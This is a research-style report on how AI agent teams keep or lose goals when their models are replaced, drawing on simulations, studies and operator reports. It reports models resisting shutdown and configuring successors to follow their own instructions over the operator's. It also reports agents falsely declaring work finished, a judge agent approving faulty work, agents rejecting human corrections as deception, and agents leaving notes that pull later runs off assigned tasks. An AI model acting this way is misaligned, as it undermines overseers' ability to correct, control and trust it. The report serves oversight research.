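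De Marzo and colleagues did not change the model during a run. The following example applies their formula to the hospital, with invented values. Opinion A is to release doubtful updates at once, and opinion B is to hold them for more tests. The old model has *β* = 1.5 and a slight bias toward releasing, *h* = 0.05, but staff once told the first agents to hold such updates and the habit stuck. The group's opinion is steady when

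*m* = tanh(1.5(*m* + 0.05)),

which has a stable solution near *m* = −0.82. About 91 percent of the agents then favor holding, despite their slight bias, because each one sees nearly all the others doing so.

The operator now switches every agent to a model that follows the majority just as strongly but has a bias of *h* = 0.2. At *β* = 1.5, an opinion can last against a bias of at most 0.138, so the habit of holding can't survive, even though the new agents inherit every displayed opinion.

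However, the habit would seem intact to an overseer who checked the team on its first morning. The first new agent to reconsider has a 13 percent chance of favoring release, compared with 9 percent for an old one. If every agent reconsiders once per round and random variation averages out, the majority doesn't flip until the ninth round.

The table shows where the group ends up in each case.

| | Displayed opinions kept | Displayed opinions wiped |
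|---|---|---|
| Old model | 91% favor holding | 94% favor releasing |
| New model | 97% favor releasing | 97% favor releasing |

Wiping the display destroys the habit even under the old model, because the agents start evenly divided and their slight bias decides the outcome. The habit would recover under that model only if at least about 58 percent of the displayed opinions favored holding. In this example, the habit lasts only if the display is kept and the model's bias is weak enough.

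Replacing the agents one at a time only delays the loss of the habit. The team abandons it once about 56 percent of the agents are new, which is the twelfth replacement in a team of twenty. After ten replacements, 83 percent of the team would still favor holding. The overseers would see only a slight decline before the reversal, because the new agents mostly go along with the majority until there are enough of them to change it. In the earlier example of 21 voters, each new agent openly disagreed, which gave the overseers a warning.

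Another possible remedy under the formula is to have three of the twenty positions always support holding, whatever the others do. Just over 80 percent of the team would then go on favoring holding, even if the other 17 positions all ran on the new model. Staff could fill the three positions, or a program could cast the fixed votes. These calculations describe average behavior in large groups, so chance could change the preference of a team of twenty sooner than calculated.

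The simulated agents saw only a list of opinions, while real agents would also have instructions, files and reasons to consider. A written rule to hold doubtful updates might act like a strong bias toward holding, so the new model could keep the habit without the majority's influence.

### Conventions and the size of the group

Some shared practices are arbitrary, such as which of two equally good names a team uses for a file. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that groups of language-model agents can form such conventions without central direction. In their naming game, two agents at a time each chose a word and earned points if the words matched.

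Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 agents play a similar game with ten letters. Each agent remembered its last two, five or ten encounters and met only its neighbors in a network. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose each letter about equally often. The agents' later agreement on a letter was therefore stored in their memories, not in the model's weights.

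The agents chose as if they expected their partners to repeat recent choices. Another model that read the same memories would probably do the same and keep the convention. A group that started with empty memories would have only about a one in ten chance of settling on the same letter, even with the same model.

The model matters more when agents on different models respond differently to the same history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups choosing between two words, with each agent remembering five encounters. When the words were "her" and "his", individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preference, but groups on Qwen and Phi models converged on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

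Group size also affected the outcome. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60 percent of the time in groups of three, 72 percent in groups of ten, 98 percent in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. In one case, Llama agents preferred one word individually but reversed that preference in groups of six or more. An operator who tests a single copy of a new model, or a team of three, may therefore misjudge what twenty copies will do together.

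Flint and colleagues also calculated whether agreement on the less favored word would be stable in very large groups. It was stable for some combinations of model and word, but for others small deviations would grow. An inherited convention might therefore last under one new model and break down under another. Each of their groups started with empty memories and ran on a single model, so nobody has yet tested this directly, or tested the mixed groups that staggered replacement creates.

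*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) came closer to testing a change of members. Twelve agents, divided into groups of four, repeatedly chose how many of their ten tokens to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each token an agent contributed returned 0.4 to that agent but 1.6 to the group. After each round, the agents also reported how much they thought others typically gave and how much one ought to give.

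Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve with agents whose prompts set a standard half as high as the one the group considered right. When they made the swap after 20 rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the others nearly closed within five rounds. When they made it at round 10, some of the gap remained. The researchers conclude that a more established norm is more resilient. They also found that discussion within the groups helped most with recovery.

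Two thirds of the old members stayed to set an example, and the newcomers ran on the same model as everyone else. The result suggests that overlap helps, but it doesn't show what would happen if all twelve agents changed at once.

### What a model identifies with

Outgoing agents can influence a replacement if they help to prepare it. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models to describe themselves as their weights, their running instance, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The training text defined what "I" meant but contained no wishes. They then asked whether each model would approve its own shutdown if another system took over its work. The table gives average approval rates.

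| What the model identifies with | Identical copy takes over | Unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its running instance | 11% | 5% |

Of the trained models, those that identified with their goal were the most willing to be replaced by a model that differed from them in every respect, including its objective. The scenario left open whether some other system still pursued their goal. Willingness to be replaced seems useful in a group that expects to replace its models often.

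But the same models were less willing to let others set their successor's aims. Hao and Ho asked each model to configure a more capable successor. Models without the added training made the successor follow the operator in 96 percent of responses. Models that identified with their goal did so in 46 percent. In 44 percent they trained the successor as their own continuation, and in 10 percent they gave their own instructions priority over the operator's.

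These were all choices in hypothetical scenarios, and the models had no power to carry them out. Still, they are a reason for caution when old agents write the instructions for new ones, as Station's agents do. An old agent attached to the group's goal may pass it on faithfully, but it might also pass on a goal that the hospital's staff had decided to change. Staff should read those instructions before the new agents start work.

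## Reports from working AI systems whose agents or models changed

Reports from working systems show how groups fared over weeks or months of real work. Most come from the people who ran the system, and most describe one case with nothing to compare it to. They rarely isolate one cause as an experiment can, because operators may change the model, the instructions and the task within the same month.

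### New sessions of the same model

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares a long coding project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. The company's engineers had agents build large web applications, such as a copy of its own chat site, over many sessions. This is instance turnover, and it went wrong in two ways. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next agent had to guess what they had been doing. Later in a project, a new agent would sometimes see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

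An agent with only a short request and a partly working application could not tell what was still missing, so it declared the unfinished job done. It had lost the goal, even though the code was intact and the model was the same. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first session expand the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Later sessions took small steps, logged their progress and left the code tidy enough for someone unfamiliar with it to continue.

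The engineers stored the list in JSON, a structured data format. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text notes, but the format doesn't prevent damaging edits. Preserving the goal therefore still depended partly on the agents not making such edits.

A list of features doesn't settle whether each one is good enough. In a later engineering post, Anthropic reports that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so an engineer added a second agent to judge it. Before each stage, the builder and the judge agreed in writing on the criteria for "done", and one stage had 27 of them.

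At first the judge found real faults, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. Several times, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he or she disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions, so the standard the judge finally applied was largely the engineer's own. In a trial with one run of each setup, a lone agent produced a video game maker whose games ignored the player's controls, while the full system produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

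### One codebase, four models

When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the same engineer had to decide which of these arrangements to keep. Cutting most of them at once gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer removed them one at a time. The new model did not need its work divided into stages. It still needed a planning agent, because without one it built a less ambitious application. The judge remained useful only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

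This is a sensible way to find leftover workarounds, but it works because faults in a bad application appear within hours, and the hospital has no test that quick for its goal.

*The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes more frequent changes. Over three weeks, Meiklejohn used five configurations of AI coding agents on a web application, with four models: Claude Opus 4.6 (twice, the second time with a longer context), GPT Codex 5.3, Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some switches were forced, for instance when credits ran out. This was one developer's project rather than a large collective, but the code and instruction file stayed in place while the models changed.

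For part of that time, Meiklejohn required every proposed change to come with two extra files, one on its scope and risks and one with test results. The instruction file included a note in bold that this was not optional, and an automatic check blocked any change without the files. Codex 5.3 supplied both with its first commit (a saved set of edits). On a similar task, Composer 2 submitted the feature alone and added the files only after the check blocked it. One of Composer 2's changes took 23 commits, only one of which contained the feature.

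Meiklejohn admits that without the check, the incomplete change would have passed human review too. The comparison rests on a few tasks that were similar but not identical. Still, it is consistent with the gain Du and colleagues measured when software enforced inherited rules. It also involves a change of model, which their transfer test did not.

Meiklejohn later removed the check, which in its last hundred runs had caught nothing that the ordinary tests would have missed. The check had made very different models follow the same procedure, but this did little to improve the software. An operator who measures only compliance could wrongly conclude that the goal behind a procedure has survived.

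Each rule that Meiklejohn kept refers to a specific past incident and slows an agent down only when it is about to do something risky. One bans database triggers, which are actions that a database performs automatically when a record changes. During a botched time-zone conversion, a trigger had stamped the current time on every record that the repairs touched, so old posts reappeared in users' feeds as if someone had just edited them. A new model reading the repaired code would find no warning against adding another trigger.

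The text of these rules has outlasted every model that worked on the project. Meiklejohn expects the next model to follow them, but doesn't report how often earlier models did, and has argued elsewhere that written rules usually don't change what agents do.

Requiring an incident behind every rule also makes effective precautions harder to justify. A hospital that has never lost a booking, perhaps because its rehearsals worked, has no incident of its own to cite for them. Its staff would have to cite another hospital's accident or a simulated one.

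### The AI Village

The longest public record of a changing group of agents comes from the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and a memory file it writes itself, and all the agents share a group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, agents are prompted to add to their memory after every 40 actions and to condense it when it grows too long. As in Station's lineages, notes carry information from an agent's past into a fresh context.

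The group's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Four agents started on April 2, 2025, and the organizers replaced three of them within 23 days. The table draws on Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* and AI Digest's timeline.

| Date | Change | What the old agent had done | What the new agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Kept pausing itself | Wrote documents that nobody used and dropped tasks it had taken on |
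| April 16 | o1 to o3 | Commented on Reddit to earn the standing to post there later, but the site suspended it first | Made images for the campaign |
| April 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempted the same tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less successfully | Found a way for the agents to share files |

The group kept its goal through these changes, but mostly not its division of labor. The fundraiser ran to its end and raised $1,984. o3 did not take over o1's Reddit role and specialized in something else. According to AI Digest's *o3*, the new agent also took charge of the spreadsheet that tracked donations.

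Several carriers could explain why the goal survived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout and did more than any other agent. The donation pages remained online. The organizers could repeat the goal at any time, and members of the public could write in the chat. The agents' notes also recorded the goal. The last memory file in AI Digest's *o1* begins with the team's target of $7,000 for two charities and the $400 raised so far. Because all of these carriers were present at once, we can't tell from the fundraiser which of them the group needed.

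The second goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Within two days in May, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* reports that the new agent immediately wrote part of the branching story and made a graphic that another agent couldn't finish because its browser kept crashing. The group eventually held its event in a San Francisco park, with about 25 people. AI Digest's *o4-mini* reports that o4-mini had made confident claims about documents that other agents later had to reconstruct. A new agent can start work on a visible project immediately and still inherit false beliefs about its progress.

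These profiles need some caution, because AI Digest had language models write them and warns that they may contain errors.

Some models also kept to their goals better than others. The same organizers assigned goals to all the agents, but according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 did not. The two models did mostly different kinds of work, so this is an observation about their character rather than a measurement. It does suggest that announcing a goal clearly to every agent is not enough if one of them tends to drift off task.

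### A planned departure and an unread archive

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the Village on February 18, 2026, after 293 days, and this time the agents prepared. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes a collection of lessons, an assessment of what knowledge the departing agent had passed on, and a template for future retirements. Another agent wrote a technical migration guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived the same day, so it had hardly any time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest member, but it joined about a dozen other colleagues.

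The newcomer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked up the group's long-held but mistaken belief that only administrators could publish websites from its shared code repositories. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* recounts that Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its first day filing reports about this bottleneck. A day later, Claude Opus 4.6 found that whoever created a repository could publish from it, and one of the human organizers confirmed this. Correcting the error meant changing 18 files of a new handbook of about 16,500 lines.

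Overlap and written records had both spread the error, which no one had checked against the software. Once someone did, it was easy to correct. An error about the group's purpose would be harder to catch, because it can't be checked against a website setting.

The following day, a dozen agents expanded a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487, which took most of the group's day. Such records help successors only if they open them, and Kozobarich, an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that they often don't. Kozobarich saw agents write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and rediscover lessons that the group had already written down. Condensed memories were also a problem because they kept conclusions but dropped the doubts and reasons behind them.

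For the hospital, this suggests that a short file the software shows to every new agent, with the reasons included, would be better than a complete history that agents must choose to search. An agent in the Village reached a similar view about its own notes. In its memory file, which appears in AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, it wrote that "Rules don't run themselves" and that every high-stakes action needs a script or written procedure.

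The Village has become less useful as a test of replacement. Agents now rarely leave, and the organizers keep adding new models, so the group grew from four agents to more than 15 by June 2026 and later to 27. Goals also usually last between one and three weeks, which leaves little time to see whether one survives a change of members.

Roles can still change hands quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, and the group began a census of the world's AI agents two days later. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* contains the notes of an agent that had been in the Village for over a year, and they list Fable 5.2 as the project's sole leader. A newcomer to a human organization would rarely take charge of experienced colleagues so soon.

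The organizers also repeated the charity fundraiser in 2026 with newer models and a similar number of hours. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) found that the newer agents raised less. Replacing agents with more capable ones therefore doesn't always serve a goal better. The result doesn't show that the newer agents cared less about the goal, because they worked without the public's help in the chat.

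### Groups that choose their newcomers

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, has no organizers who assign a common goal, and agents come and go constantly. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 42 of its forums between January and May 2026, with 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. They represented each post as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how alike a forum's posts were in a given week by averaging over all pairs:

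*C* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ),

where *n* is the number of posts and **e**ᵢ is the list for post *i*. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ.

Posts across the site grew less alike over the 18 weeks. Within forums, similarity clearly rose in 12, mostly specialized ones, and clearly fell in eight. Agents that were active for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike in any of the 12 forums where similarity rose, which suggests that the rise did not come from agents learning to write like their neighbors.

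The membership had changed instead. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they chose (average similarity 0.47) more than a randomly chosen other forum (0.34). Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer than those that didn't (3.7 weeks against 3.4) and posted more often. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 agents write mainly about regulation. If 20 of the others leave and 20 newcomers with that interest arrive, the share rises to 80 percent without any agent changing how it writes.

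A group can therefore keep or even sharpen its character through turnover if the newcomers fit it. Simon made a similar point about the Forest Service, which hired foresters who already shared its values. But forums with a higher share of newcomers converged less. Li and colleagues also measured language rather than goals. They could not see the standing instructions that shape each agent's interests, so some of what looks like an agent's choice of forum may be its owner's.

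In the hospital's case, the operator chooses the new model. It could test several candidates on the old team's past cases and pick the one whose decisions most often match the team's.

### Goals that nobody assigned

In August 2026, OpenAI and independent investigators at METR and Redwood Research reported incidents in which agents left notes in shared files. These notes drew agents in later, separate runs away from their assigned tasks and into joint projects. Sunehag treats the incidents as a case of agents forming a new kind of organization without authorization.

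The later agents had not taken part in the earlier runs, so they must have picked up these unwanted goals from the files. Replacing every agent would be a poor remedy if the replacements could read the same notes.

### The people around the agents

Human overseers were present before and after every planned replacement in these reports, and they carried goals across it. Meiklejohn decided which rules to keep and reviewed the agents' work. Anthropic's engineer supplied the judge's standards. The Village's organizers announce each goal, repeat it in the agents' standing instructions and usually send one to four other messages a week. The agents also need the organizers' approval before contacting strangers. Binksmith says the organizers sometimes step in when the agents stray far from a goal and sometimes wait to see what happens.

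A group that returns to its goal after such a message might not have been able to do so without the message. An operator could test this by replacing the agents in two similar groups, repeating the goal to only one group, and comparing what the groups do. None of these reports includes such a test.

Overseers can also miss a lot. The Village's organizers say they don't examine much of what their agents produce, and Meiklejohn's review would have let through the change that the automatic check stopped. If a goal depends on people noticing every lapse, it becomes less secure as the agents do more work.

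Agents do not always accept correction, either. Kozobarich describes agents in the Village who spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans said it had never existed, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote in the group's history that they had been right to trust their shared experience over the authorities. In another case, the agents voted out a colleague that had suffered a technical fault. An organizer confirmed the fault, but one agent's memory still recorded that the colleague had lied about it.

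A newcomer who read either record would learn to doubt the people responsible for the group's goals. The hospital's staff should therefore check how the archive describes their past corrections before giving it to new agents.
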